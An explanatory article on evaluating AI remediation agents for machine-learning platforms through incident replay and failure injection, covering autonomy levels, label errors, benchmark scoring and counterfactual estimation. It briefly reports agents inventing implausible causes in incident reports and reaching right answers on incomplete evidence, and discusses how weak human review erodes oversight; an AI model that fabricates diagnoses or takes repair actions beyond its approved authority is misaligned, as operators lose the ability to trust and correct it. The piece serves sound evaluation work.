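# Testing AI remediation on machine-learning platforms with incident replay and failure injection before widening its authority

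## What is tested, and what the test decides

A machine-learning platform is the shared computing system an organisation uses to prepare data, train models and run them. When part of it breaks, an on-call engineer has traditionally read the logs, worked out what went wrong, and restarted a job or taken a machine out of service. Operators have begun to hand some of this work to a remediation component, software that chooses a repair and may also carry it out. It is usually an agent built on a language model, which calls a tool, reads the result and then picks the next call.

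Before operators let an AI remediation component act with less supervision, they can test it in two ways. Incident replay gives the component the evidence from a past incident and scores what it concludes or proposes. Failure injection deliberately introduces a fault into a running system so that testers can observe how the system and the component respond. The results help operators decide whether to promote the component to a higher automation tier, where it can take more steps without human approval. Each promotion applies to a stated class of incidents and actions, so a component might be allowed to restart small jobs on its own but still need permission to remove a machine.

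### The platform and its repairs

*Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl, 2023) describes a general architecture for these platforms, based on a literature review, a survey of tools and eight expert interviews. Data pipelines turn raw records into features, the inputs a model uses, such as a customer's purchases over the past thirty days. A workflow orchestrator runs the pipeline's tasks in order of dependency. A feature store keeps these features in two databases, an offline one for experiments and training and a faster online one for live predictions. Training jobs run on clusters of processors, mostly GPUs. A model registry stores the trained models and records the data, code and parameters used to produce each. A serving layer uses the models to answer requests, one at a time or in large batches.

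Each part needs different repairs. In a pipeline, a remediation component might rerun a failed task or restore the previous version of the code. In the serving layer, it might add capacity, or it might mark the current model unfit, fetch an older one from the registry and switch traffic to it. In the feature store, it might recompute missing values, but refreshing only one of the two databases would create a mismatch between training features and live features. Li, Ranganathan and colleagues (2023), in *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store*, describe such mismatches as a common problem.

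Some companies already routinely automate repairs to their training clusters. A large training job spreads one model over thousands of GPUs that work in step, so one stuck machine leaves all the others idle. Jobs therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that evicts machines, restarts jobs, rolls back code and reloads checkpoints. It follows programmed rules and does not use a language model. Across 19 jobs of at least 9,600 GPUs each, evicting a machine based on real-time checks resolved 32.52% of failures, simply retrying resolved 22.70%, and rolling back recent code resolved 9.20%. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training stack in which language-model agents diagnose faults by comparing each machine's metrics with those of its peers and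 with its own metrics from when it was healthy. The system then isolates the suspect machine and checks whether the job's performance recovers.

### A stalled job and a late table

The example used throughout is a remediation component that handles stalled training jobs and late feature data. It has four options: restart a job from a checkpoint, drain a suspect GPU node (move work off the machine and stop sending it new work), roll back a pipeline to an earlier version, or do nothing.

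Stalled jobs are hard to diagnose because when one process fails to join a communication step, all the others wait, and a healthy one may be the first to report a timeout. According to *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a wrong decision can then restart the job on the same faulty machine, quarantine a good machine, or restore corrupted state. A hung job also writes no logs until the communication library times out, which takes 30 or 60 minutes according to Wan and colleagues. They traced 26 hangs in ByteDance's largest jobs over one month, 21 to infrastructure and five to users' own code. Draining a node in one of those five cases would remove a healthy machine, and the job could stall again at the same line of code. Draining would not help with every infrastructure hang either, since some begin in the software that manages the network switches.

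Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish failures, errors and faults in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is the event in which a service departs from correct service, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it produces an error. At ByteDance, for example, a job hung during an evaluation step, and ByteRobust's analysis of what each process was executing pointed to a group of six machines. The system evicted all six and restarted training on standbys. Several days of stress testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores. Those defects were the fault, the blocked exchanges between machines were the error, and the halt in training was the failure.

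The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter for testing because a cause is someone's finding, which can be wrong or incomplete. For example, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that on a cluster of 63 nodes, three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training over 73 days. A component that always suspected those three would often agree with the operators, but an exclusion records only a decision to leave a machine out, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed defect.

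The right response to late feature data also depends on the cause. Suppose a nightly pipeline has not delivered by morning and the online store still holds yesterday's values. If a change to the pipeline's code slowed it down, a rollback is a sensible repair. If the source table arrived four hours late, a rollback would not supply the missing data, and the component should wait. Waiting can also be right for hardware. ByteRobust tolerates a couple of network alerts within five minutes before it evicts a machine, because some network cards and switches recover by themselves. A test that never rewards inaction would favour a component that always intervenes.

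### Who approves the repair

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have published a scale of authority for this kind of software. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, defines five levels according to who performs each step of the incident response.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
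| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Human | Human |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Human | Software |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software, for bounded actions in defined scenarios | Software |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software, over several steps and in unfamiliar incidents |

These entries follow the definitions in the paper's text, which differ slightly from its summary grid. In the grid, the approval column is headed "Mitigate" and monitoring is automated even at L0.

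When a job stalls and one node looks suspicious, an L1 component names the node and an engineer drains it. At L2, the component prepares the drain and carries it out once the engineer agrees. At L3, it drains the node by itself, and the engineer may hear of it afterwards. An L4 component would also notice that the job had stalled again, return the node to service, try rolling back the code, and keep working on the incident until the platform was stable.

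Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move from L2 to L3 a "critical step", and simple arithmetic shows why. Let *e* be the share of incidents in which the component proposes a wrong action, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that human reviewers stop. At L2, wrong actions reach the platform at a rate of *e*(1 − *c*). At L3, reviewers stop none, so the rate is *e*. With invented but plausible figures of *e* = 3% and *c* = 80%, a thousand incidents yield 30 wrong proposals, of which six reach the platform at L2 and all 30 at L3. The platform therefore suffers five times as many wrong repairs at L3, even though the component's error rate is unchanged.

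A clean record at L2 is weaker evidence than it looks because it reflects both the component and its reviewers. An operator who counts only the executed actions will miss the 24 proposals that reviewers rejected. But if tired engineers approve nearly everything, *c* is close to zero and the platform is already running at something like L3, though nobody decided that it should.

A person who approves drains one at a time may notice that a fifth request in ten minutes looks odd. Software acting alone can repeat a mistake across many jobs before anyone notices, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that its errors may spread further and faster than a human operator's. They add that an action's risk depends on when it is taken. For example, taking a group of servers out of the traffic rotation may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional peak. Passing a test in quiet conditions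 is therefore little evidence that the software will act safely during a peak.

In Google's paper, L1 mostly requires that suitable tools exist and are adopted, while L2 requires confidence in the proposals and a safe way to execute them. L3 requires high precision and reliability in defined scenarios, with "statistically significant success rates" against incident data that human experts have verified. Google's own agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. L4 depends on handling long, changing incidents from beginning to end, which is a different ability from choosing one correct action.

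### Three claims a test might support

Passing a test might mean that a component's diagnosis was right, that the action it proposed was right, or that carrying out the action left the system healthy. Because these are separate claims, *AIOpsLab*, Microsoft's open-source framework for testing agents that run cloud services, sets separate tasks for detecting an incident, locating it, diagnosing it, and mitigating it.

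In ByteDance's evaluation hang, the job was running again days before anyone knew which machines were defective. A strict grader of diagnoses would still have marked ByteRobust down for flagging four machines with no known defect. ByteRobust's designers accept this imprecision because thousands of GPUs stand idle while engineers work out exactly which machines are at fault.

A correct diagnosis can also lead to a bad repair. Some faulty GPUs return wrong numbers without raising an alarm, and Wang points out that the newest checkpoint may already contain them. A component could identify the right GPU, drain its node and restart the job from that corrupted checkpoint. Even a reasonable, approved action may not work. In an incident that Google Cloud describes, the agent proposed a restart and the engineer authorised it, but the restart failed.

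If performance returns after a node is isolated, that is useful but not conclusive evidence that the diagnosis was correct, although *SIGMA* treats it as validation. Isolating a node in synchronous training usually means restarting the job, and at ByteDance more than a fifth of failures went away on a plain retry. Some recoveries would therefore have happened whichever node the agents had picked.

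Incident replay bears mainly on diagnosis. Testers assemble a snapshot, meaning the stored logs, metrics, traces and system state that the component may query, and compare its conclusion with a reference answer, usually the cause or repair on which human responders settled. They can score a proposed action in the same way, but nothing executes, so replay alone cannot establish that the system would have recovered. (Wang and the ByteDance engineers use "replay" for something else, rerunning part of a training computation to find a bad machine.)

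Failure injection can address all three claims, because the testers know which fault they injected and the component can act on a system that responds. In AIOpsLab, an orchestrator sits between the agent and a live service. It starts the workload, triggers the fault, and checks and carries out each of the agent's tool calls. The result still depends on an oracle, the check that decides whether a diagnosis or repair counts as correct. For the stalled job, an oracle that checks only for a running process would pass a restart from a corrupted checkpoint.

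### Where failure injection came from

Companies first used failure injection to test their services and their staff. Amazon created its GameDay exercises in the early 2000s under Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter. In a panel discussion in *Communications of the ACM*, Robbins recalls warning the whole company months ahead, then cutting the power to a facility without further notice. Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's equivalent, describes a test that took down the building housing the paging system, so thousands of alerts piled up and reached nobody. Netflix made such tests routine. Its Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, and its Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire cloud region. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method behind these practices: choose a measure of normal service (at Netflix, the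 number of video streams that start each second), predict that it will stay steady, inject a realistic event for one group of users, and compare them with a group left alone.

Basiri and colleagues also insist on experimenting in production because no test environment reproduces everything. Artificial clients, for example, behave differently from real ones. Another article in Communications of the ACM makes the same case and adds that a failure to recover in a staging environment has no consequences, which can let unexamined assumptions into the design. This advice is harder to follow when testing a remediation component. Netflix's engineers had built services to survive the loss of a machine, whereas an unproven agent might respond to that loss by draining ten healthy machines. A separate test system contains the damage but is less realistic, which can be a serious limitation on a training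 cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a storage bottleneck that operators encountered at 60 nodes but had not seen in tests on two to four.

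## Replaying recorded incidents

Incident replay uses records from real clusters, so it can include problems that a small test system could not reproduce, such as a bottleneck that appears only at 60 nodes. Because nothing executes, testers can replay thousands of incidents without risk to the platform and repeat the test whenever they change the component.

To build a replay, testers choose an incident, save the evidence before the monitoring system deletes it, remove anything that people learned afterwards, and write the reference answer. They then run the component several times and score its conclusion and the steps it took. A mistake at any stage can make the component look better or worse than it is.

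Datadog and Google have described how they replay production incidents to test their agents. *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, by Barton, explains how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tests its investigation agent, Bits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google describe nightly evaluations of the company's agents. Both are companies' accounts of their own products. Researchers have also published replay benchmarks that outsiders can examine, but several of these contain recordings of faults that the researchers injected into demonstration applications.

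### Choosing incidents

Datadog's engineers first tested each of Bits's tools separately, which missed failures that arose when Bits combined the results. They then added a feature that took the name of the affected service from the alert and gave it to Bits at the start. The feature worked in a handful of test cases, but it also pulled in irrelevant data and made unrelated investigations worse. The team found out only when investigations began to fail widely inside the company. On a training platform, a change that helps the component find faulty GPUs might also lead it to blame hardware for late feature data. A replay set therefore needs to include incidents that the latest change was not meant to affect.

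The meaning of a pass rate depends on how the incidents were selected. Many of Datadog's replays come from investigations that customers left feedback on, and Barton says the team looks for negative feedback and the hardest cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting pass rate does not estimate how often Bits succeeds in production. Google uses a rolling set of recent incidents, which should stay closer to current conditions, although Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how an incident qualifies.

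A replay set also needs no-fault controls, cases in which nothing needs repair, so that it rewards inaction where inaction is right. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident-Arena* that ORCA-bench, a benchmark built on recorded telemetry, has 884 incident tasks and 195 no-fault controls. They compared 13 benchmarks for operations agents, including their own, and found that only ORCA-bench fully tests for cases where changing nothing is correct. They also report that the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. For the component that handles stalled jobs, a useful control would be a job that pauses for several minutes to write a large checkpoint and then continues.

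### Saving the evidence

Monitoring systems keep detailed data for a limited time, and nobody can rebuild it afterward. To replay a stalled job, testers would therefore need to save each machine's metrics, the point each process had reached in the code, the network counters and the list of recent code changes. Datadog's snapshots preserve the queries an investigator would need and the relationships between signals, but not the raw data. Datadog uses these snapshots to build a simulated environment for Bits to investigate.

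Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead store the responses of diagnostic tools in *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark that uses Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across a cluster of machines. They inject a fault into a live cluster, confirm that the expected symptoms appear, then run 12 diagnostic tools on the relevant parts of the system and save every response in a snapshot. An agent under test calls the same tools and receives the saved responses. Snapshots hold an average of 599 responses for Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made of 11 services, and 1,708 for TrainTicket, a booking system with 41.

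Answering an agent's queries from saved results lets it decide what to look at next, as an engineer would, while giving every agent the same evidence. Live tests cannot guarantee the same evidence, because an injected fault may be more severe on one run than on another. But a query outside the saved set returns an error or an empty result. In a replay of a production incident, an empty result might mean that a machine logged no errors or that nobody saved its log. Testers should label these two cases differently, or the agent may judge a faulty machine healthy because its log is missing.

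Snapshots can also leave out too much unrelated data. Datadog's early snapshots held little beyond the signals connected to the cause, and Bits seemed more accurate in replay than in real investigations. The engineers therefore added components that shared a platform, team or monitor with those in the causal chain, or that had similar names. They discarded many early cases and regenerated them with the wider scope. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of cases by 35%.

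*How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, an earlier Datadog article by Shan and Ratchford, shows why unrelated signals matter. In one incident, messages were piling up in Kafka, a system that passes data between programs, because Kafka had become slow to record which messages had been processed. An early version of Bits made 12 tool calls, one of which found the cause. But the other calls returned alarming errors from an upstream service, and Bits gave the wrong answer. This version would probably have given the correct diagnosis if it had been tested on a snapshot without those errors.

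Barton reports that the wider snapshots made the evaluations predictive of production behaviour, but publishes no data comparing the two. A convincing comparison would show, for each type of incident, the replay pass rate and the share of later live diagnoses that engineers confirmed. Barton also doesn't say whether the 11% fall is relative or in percentage points. The set lost a third of its cases at the same time, so a change in the mix of incidents may explain some of the fall.

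### Removing what people learned later

By the time anyone builds a replay, the platform's records usually contain the answer. Someone may have retitled the ticket to name the faulty node, and the maintenance log may show that an engineer drained it. If a snapshot of the ByteDance hang included the later stress-test results, the AI could look up the answer instead of having to make a difficult diagnosis.

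Testers choose a cut-off time, and every tool must return what it would have returned then. Logs and metrics have timestamps, so filtering them is fairly easy. Records that keep only the latest value are harder to reconstruct. A model registry, for example, might show which version serves traffic today but not which one served it when the alert fired.

Cutting off the evidence at the first alert is the strictest choice, but it can be unfair to a component that would normally keep watching a hung job until its logs appeared. Testers could instead release the evidence in stages, so that a timeout message appears only when the replay reaches the minute it was logged. They have to stop at the first human intervention, because later evidence reflects the responder's actions. If an engineer drained node 17 and the job recovered, the later metrics would point to node 17.

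A component's memory can also leak the answer. AI Operator draws on examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, so a fair replay has to remove the incident under test from those examples, along with any later incident report that discusses it. Google uses its reconstructed records of human responses both to improve its agents and to evaluate them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe how the company keeps the two uses separate, although testing on recent incidents should reduce the overlap.

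Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, added the discussions attached to incident reports to an agent's inputs and were surprised to see no significant improvement. That experiment tested whether discussions are useful, so it is weak evidence that leaving them in a snapshot would be harmless, since a single message such as "it was node 17" could give away the answer.

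Replays made from injected faults can also contain traces of the testing tools. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of Kubernetes incidents, models that investigated for too long tended to list the fault-injection software as a cause. The benchmark counts this as an error, although the models had found something real that would not be present in an ordinary incident.

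R2Act, a benchmark that tests whether a correct diagnosis leads to a workable repair, shows a different form of the problem. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected logs before, during and after each injected fault, along with the injection tool's status, which includes the fault's target. The models may never have seen that status, since the evidence they were given is described as logs, events, metrics and runtime state. But the published example record includes logs from after the fault had ended, which an engineer would not have during an incident.

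Filtering cannot remove what a language model learned in training, which is a reason to prefer recent and unpublished incidents. ITBench-AA keeps 19 of its 59 tasks private.

### Writing the reference answer

A reference answer can be true but too shallow. Shan and Ratchford describe an alert about programs that kept crashing. An early version of Bits concluded that one program had run out of memory. A later version found that a burst of abnormally large messages had used up the memory. If the reference answer were only "out of memory", both versions would pass, though an engineer who relied on the early diagnosis might add memory without stopping the large messages.

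The answer should be specific enough for someone to choose the repair. For example, "faulty GPU in node 17" identifies the machine to drain, but "communication timeout" does not. Google applies this standard to the repairs its agents propose, counting a rollback as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, including the program and version. Exact matching gives no credit for vague advice, but it may also reject a different repair that would have worked equally well.

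Researchers who inject a fault know what it was, but they still have to decide what evidence would demonstrate it, and people disagree about that. In Cloud-OpsBench, two auditors checked every description of the required evidence and a third practitioner settled disputes, which led to revisions in 9.4% of cases. For a production incident, someone also has to judge the cause, so the reference answers are likely to contain more errors.

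Google sorts its reference answers, or labels, by quality. Human experts verify the gold labels. Programs generate the silver labels, which must reach a minimum quality when compared with gold ones. Simple automated rules generate the bronze labels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish an agent's true precision, the share of its proposals that are right, from its observed precision, the share that match the labels.

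Suppose, as an invented example, that a component is right in 95% of incidents and 10% of the labels are wrong. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the observed precision is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. In a thousand incidents, the component and the labels agree on 855 and disagree on 145, and the component is right in 95 of those disagreements. If experts recheck 40 of the disagreements at random, they should find the component right in about 26. Scaling that to all 145 adds about 94 correct answers to the 855, which gives an estimate of 94.9%, close to the true 95%. Google corrects its labels by sending a varied sample of incidents to human reviewers, but publishes neither its formula nor its sample sizes.

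Errors that the component and the labels share are more dangerous. Suppose the component is right in 80% of incidents, and the label contains the same mistake in half of the rest. If the other labels are correct, the observed precision is 90%. Rechecking the disagreements would miss the 100 shared mistakes per thousand incidents, because they all count as agreements. Experts have to sample the agreements too, and they should write down their own answer before they see the component's.

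### When the component helps to write the answers

Datadog's labels could repeat Bits's own errors because Bits helps write them. When a customer comments on an investigation, the platform combines the comment with Bits's findings to produce a cause and a snapshot. Bits then clarifies vague remarks and sets out the chain of events from the cause to the alert. Reviewers now refine this draft instead of assembling the account themselves. The time to validate each label fell by more than 95% in a week, and the company has since reduced human involvement further. Software gives each label confidence scores and sends low-scoring ones to a person.

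The customer's comment is independent information, so Bits is not grading only its own work, though how much the comment adds depends on what the customer wrote. In an example from Barton, a customer writes only that "it was slow", and Bits turns this into a statement about delays in a specific service. If Bits picks the wrong service, later versions could be scored as correct for repeating the mistake. The snapshot may have the same bias, since its queries also come from the investigation. A better version that looked somewhere new might find the data missing from the snapshot.

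Barton reports that the quality of the recorded causes improved by roughly 30% and that several studies compared them with human judgements. The article doesn't give an error rate for the labels or show how often reviewers overruled Bits. An operator could estimate the error rate by asking engineers to diagnose a random sample of incidents without seeing the draft.

Google's gold labels have a milder version of the risk. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which repairs resolved it, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. This saves tedious work, but an engineer at the end of a long incident may accept a suggestion that merely looks plausible.

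Such errors matter because Google lets an agent act without approval only after statistically significant success against gold labels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the required success rate, the number of incidents or AI Operator's results. A significance test assumes the labels are correct. In the example with shared mistakes, testing ten times as many incidents would make the 90% estimate more precise, but the true figure would still be 80%.

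### Running and scoring the component

A component built on a language model may investigate the same snapshot differently each time, so one run is not enough to test it. Datadog's measures include pass@k, which credits the agent if it succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts. A component with a 70% chance of success on each independent run will succeed at least once in three attempts 97.3% of the time, but on all three only 34.3% of the time. Pass@k is therefore useful for checking whether the component can solve the incident at all, but the 70% single-run rate is more relevant if an operator plans to let it act on its first answer.

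ITBench-AA runs each task three times and averages the scores. A model scores zero if it misses any independent cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of listed items that are real causes, so naming one faulty node and three healthy ones earns 25%. This scoring suits a component that can drain machines, because any healthy machine it wrongly names could be taken out of service. When Artificial Analysis and IBM launched the benchmark in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard. At launch, longer investigations did not reliably lead to higher scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%.

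The older OpenRCA benchmark grades only the final cause. It contains 335 real failures and 68 GB of telemetry, and the best model initially solved about 11% of the failures, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also labels the steps that connect the cause to the symptoms. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that many correct answers on the new version lacked those steps.

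Cloud-OpsBench measures this in detail. In one case, a service receives requests but has nowhere to send them, because no program has the label it looks for. To demonstrate the cause, an agent must establish that no programs are attached to the service (M1). It must then either read a configuration file that shows the mismatch (M4), or check both the label the service requires (M2) and the labels the programs have (M3). An agent that establishes M1 and M2 but never checks M3 has met the first condition and half of the second. It scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 for coverage and fails the stricter test of evidence closure, which requires both conditions to be fully met.

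Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on 754 cases. The best accuracy was 78% on Online Boutique and 68% on TrainTicket. GPT-5 named the right component and fault in 68% of Online Boutique cases but completed the evidence in only 39%. In 33.1% of cases it was right without having gathered enough evidence. (Fu and colleagues quote 76% accuracy and 38% closure for this benchmark, a pair that does not appear in its main results table.)

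The researchers then read 100 runs, from three models, that had reached the right answer on incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause. In the other 5, the agent had found a valid route that the benchmark's designers had overlooked.

Stopping at a revealing message works only if the incident produces one. The hardest TrainTicket cases involve slow machines and networks, where every service can look healthy. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. An operator who replays mostly well-logged failures could see a high score and learn little about how the AI handles silent ones, such as a GPU that returns wrong numbers.

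A model can also gather all the required evidence and still reach the wrong diagnosis, as Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did in 21.7% of Online Boutique cases. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) examined such lapses in reasoning on OpenRCA and another dataset, sorted them into 16 types, and identified some that predict a wrong answer.

The software around the model also affects replay scores. When Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed and replaced a simple agent loop with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accuracy on Online Boutique rose from 81% to 86% and evidence closure from 68% to 83%. A replay score therefore applies to the whole component, and an operator who changes its prompts, tools or model needs to replay the incidents again.

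### What an average can hide

Suppose a component correctly diagnoses 95% of stalled jobs but only 60% of late data deliveries. If stalled jobs make up 80% of the replay set and late deliveries the rest, its overall score is 88%. A team relying on that score could give the component more authority over data pipelines even though it misdiagnoses 40% of late deliveries.

In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) found the same weakness in published comparisons. They ran 16 diagnostic methods on 11 systems from OpenRCA and two other benchmark families. For each pair of methods, they compared one method's average lead over the other with how much that lead varied between systems. Fourteen of the 15 average leads that were larger than their variation held on every system, while six of the eight that were smaller than their variation reversed on at least one system.

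Some rankings also depended on mistakes in the test software. One released program read a different input table from the one its documentation described, and this alone reversed a comparison. An unpinned software version and a duplicated column heading each caused a method to return its input columns in their original order, with no error message. None of the 23 papers that Hu and colleagues examined had released the per-case results that would let others find such faults. An operator who keeps the output of every replay can check whether a surprising score comes from the component or from the test.

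### From a correct diagnosis to a valid repair

Even a well-supported diagnosis may not help much in choosing a repair. In one TrainTicket case, an agent earned full marks for correctly concluding that a service was trying to reach its database on the wrong port. The agent confirmed that port 34001 refused connections but never looked up the correct port, 3306, which it needed to fix the problem.

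R2Act measures the gap between diagnosing an incident and proposing a valid repair. Qi and colleagues injected eight kinds of faults into Online Boutique and kept 302 incidents that passed their quality checks. For each incident, they listed the valid repairs, each with its operation and target. They then tested five language models with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's input. The models identified the affected service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, its repair was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases.

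The share of valid repairs depended on the type of fault. It was 92% to 100% for crashed programs, overloaded processors and network delays, where the right response was a restart or extra capacity. No repairs were valid for faults in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. The models usually identified the affected service, but restarting it would not fix the broken name lookup. A replay of training-platform incidents could similarly show that restarts go well and pipeline rollbacks go badly, even when their diagnosis scores are the same.

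As a control, Qi and colleagues gave the correct diagnosis to a fixed rule that assigned one repair to each type of fault. The rule produced valid repairs in 59.9% of incidents. The best language model did so in 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly, so it was barely better than the rule at choosing a repair.

Not every invalid repair plan in R2Act is harmful. About 68% of the invalid plans used the wrong operation, but nearly 30% used a plausible operation and failed to meet the benchmark's requirements, for example because they left out a necessary detail. Software that executes repairs might reject such a plan, and the component could try again. Even so, an operator would not want to grant the component more authority based on its diagnosis score when so many of its plans would fail or do the wrong thing.

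Qi and colleagues also carried out one model's plans on a live cluster. All 146 plans they had marked as valid restored the service. However, they counted a recovery only if the plan was already marked as valid, so their results do not show how many of the other 156 plans would have worked. They could find out by injecting the same faults again and checking every recovery. An operator replaying last month's stalled job has only the record of what the engineer did, so they cannot tell whether the component's different repair would have worked.

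## Why a record cannot show what an untried action would have done

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if someone had taken a different action in the same incident. Suppose a training job stalled at 02:10, the on-call engineer restarted it from a checkpoint, and it was running again by 02:25. If the remediation component proposes draining node 17 instead, the counterfactual outcome is what the drain would have done.

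Metrics recorded after the restart cannot show what a drain would have done. If the component proposed a drain and the replay then returned the healthy post-restart readings from 02:30, the drain would appear to have worked. *SREGym* (2026), which describes a benchmark that runs on live systems, criticizes snapshots partly because an agent using them cannot observe how the system responds over time.

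### Agreement with the responder

Testers who do not know what an untried action would have done can instead pass the component if it proposes what the engineer did. *ActionNex* (2026) evaluates a system for managing cloud outages in this way. It uses two answer lists, one containing actions extracted from outage records and the other keeping only those that official playbooks support. The first list is noisy because engineers sometimes discuss an action without carrying it out. But even a perfect list of what engineers did would not show which action would have worked best.

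The invented figures below show how misleading agreement can be. They cover 200 stalled jobs, half stalled by software hangs and half by faulty nodes. A job counts as recovered if the first repair got it running again.

| Cause | Responders' action | Jobs | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software hang | Restart | 90 | 81 |
| Software hang | Drain | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty node | Restart | 30 | 6 |
| Faulty node | Drain | 70 | 56 |

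A component that always restarts would agree with the responders in 120 of the 200 cases (60%), and one that always drains would agree in 80 (40%). But restarts rarely helped when a node was faulty, and the method described next gives estimated recovery rates of 55% for always restarting and 85% for always draining. The responders recovered 152 jobs, or 76%. A component that always agreed with them could therefore recover fewer jobs than one that always drained.

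### Estimating the missing outcomes

Responders drained 80 of the stalled jobs, and 65 of those (81%) recovered. Faulty nodes caused 70 of those 80 stalls but only half of all stalls. A component that always drained would face a different mix of incidents, so 81% is not a reliable estimate of how often its jobs would recover.

Looking only at cases where the new system would have made the recorded choice is sound if the original choices were random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studied software that picks a news story for each visitor to Yahoo!'s front page. In this kind of problem, called a contextual bandit, the software sees the situation, chooses one action, and learns the result of that action alone. The researchers collected about 40 million events from visitors to whom Yahoo! had shown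 randomly chosen stories. To evaluate a new algorithm, they kept only the events in which it would have chosen the story actually shown.

Li and colleagues proved that this method gives unbiased estimates when the logged choices are uniformly random and the events are independent. Its estimated click rates were also very close to those from live traffic. However, with about 20 stories to choose from, the method keeps only about one event in 20 and discards the rest. Yahoo! had plenty of events, but an operator who chose at random among four repairs for 200 stalled jobs would have only about 50 usable records.

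Discarding events also leaves software that learns as it goes with less data to learn from before conditions change. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news story stays active for only a few hours to two days. An algorithm that sees one event in 20 has little chance to learn about a story before it goes stale. A component that learns from past incidents would have the same difficulty on a platform whose software changes every week.

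Engineers do not choose repairs at random, so an operator has to correct for their preferences. The inverse-propensity estimator does this by giving more weight to actions that responders rarely took. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues, in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, write it in this form:

V(π) = (1/N) × Σ 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] × rᵢ / pᵢ

Here N is the number of incidents and π is the component's rule for choosing an action. For incident i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the responder's action, rᵢ is the outcome (1 if the job recovered, 0 if not), and pᵢ is the probability that responders would take that action in that situation. The bracketed term equals 1 when the component would have chosen the same action and 0 otherwise.

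Responders drained one hang in ten, so each drained hang counts as ten. They drained seven in ten faulty nodes, so each drained faulty node counts as about 1.4. The estimate for always draining is (9/0.1 + 56/0.7)/200 = (90 + 80)/200 = 85%. For always restarting, it is (81/0.9 + 6/0.3)/200 = 55%.

An operator should still not choose the component that always drains. Restarting recovered 90% of the hangs too, so a component that restarted hangs and drained faulty nodes would also score 85%, without taking healthy machines out of service in the 100 hangs. The estimator can reflect this difference only if the operator subtracts a penalty from r for each healthy machine drained.

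### When the estimate breaks down

Just over half of the estimated recoveries, 90 of 170, come from the ten drained hangs. If one more of those hangs had failed to recover, the estimated recovery rate would have dropped from 85% to 80%. One more failure among the 70 drained faulty nodes would have lowered it by only 0.7 points. With nine successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate for hangs runs from about 60% to 98%. Even if the figure for faulty nodes were exact, the overall rate could lie between about 70% and 89%.

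*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) gives the variance for a single incident as the average of r²(1/p − 1). The factor 1/p − 1 is 9 for the hangs and about 0.43 for the faulty nodes, so the rare cases account for most of the uncertainty.

If responders had never drained a hang, p would be zero and the method would fail. Leaving the hangs out of the sum gives 80/200, or 40%, which treats every hang as a failure. Averaging only the drained jobs gives 80%, which assumes that hangs respond to draining just as faulty nodes do. The data support neither assumption. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if draining never fixes a hang, to 90%, if it always does. Records of ten thousand more faulty nodes would not narrow that range. Such gaps are most likely for repairs that engineers consider dangerous, and those are the repairs an operator most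 needs to check before letting software use them.

The estimator also relies on the record including every reason for the responders' choice. Suppose they drained those ten hung jobs because a colleague had mentioned network trouble on the same machines, but nobody recorded this. Draining might work in 90% of such cases but in only half of the other 90 hangs. Always draining would then recover 54 hung jobs and 80 jobs on faulty nodes, or 67% overall. The estimate would still be 85%, because the record would be the same.

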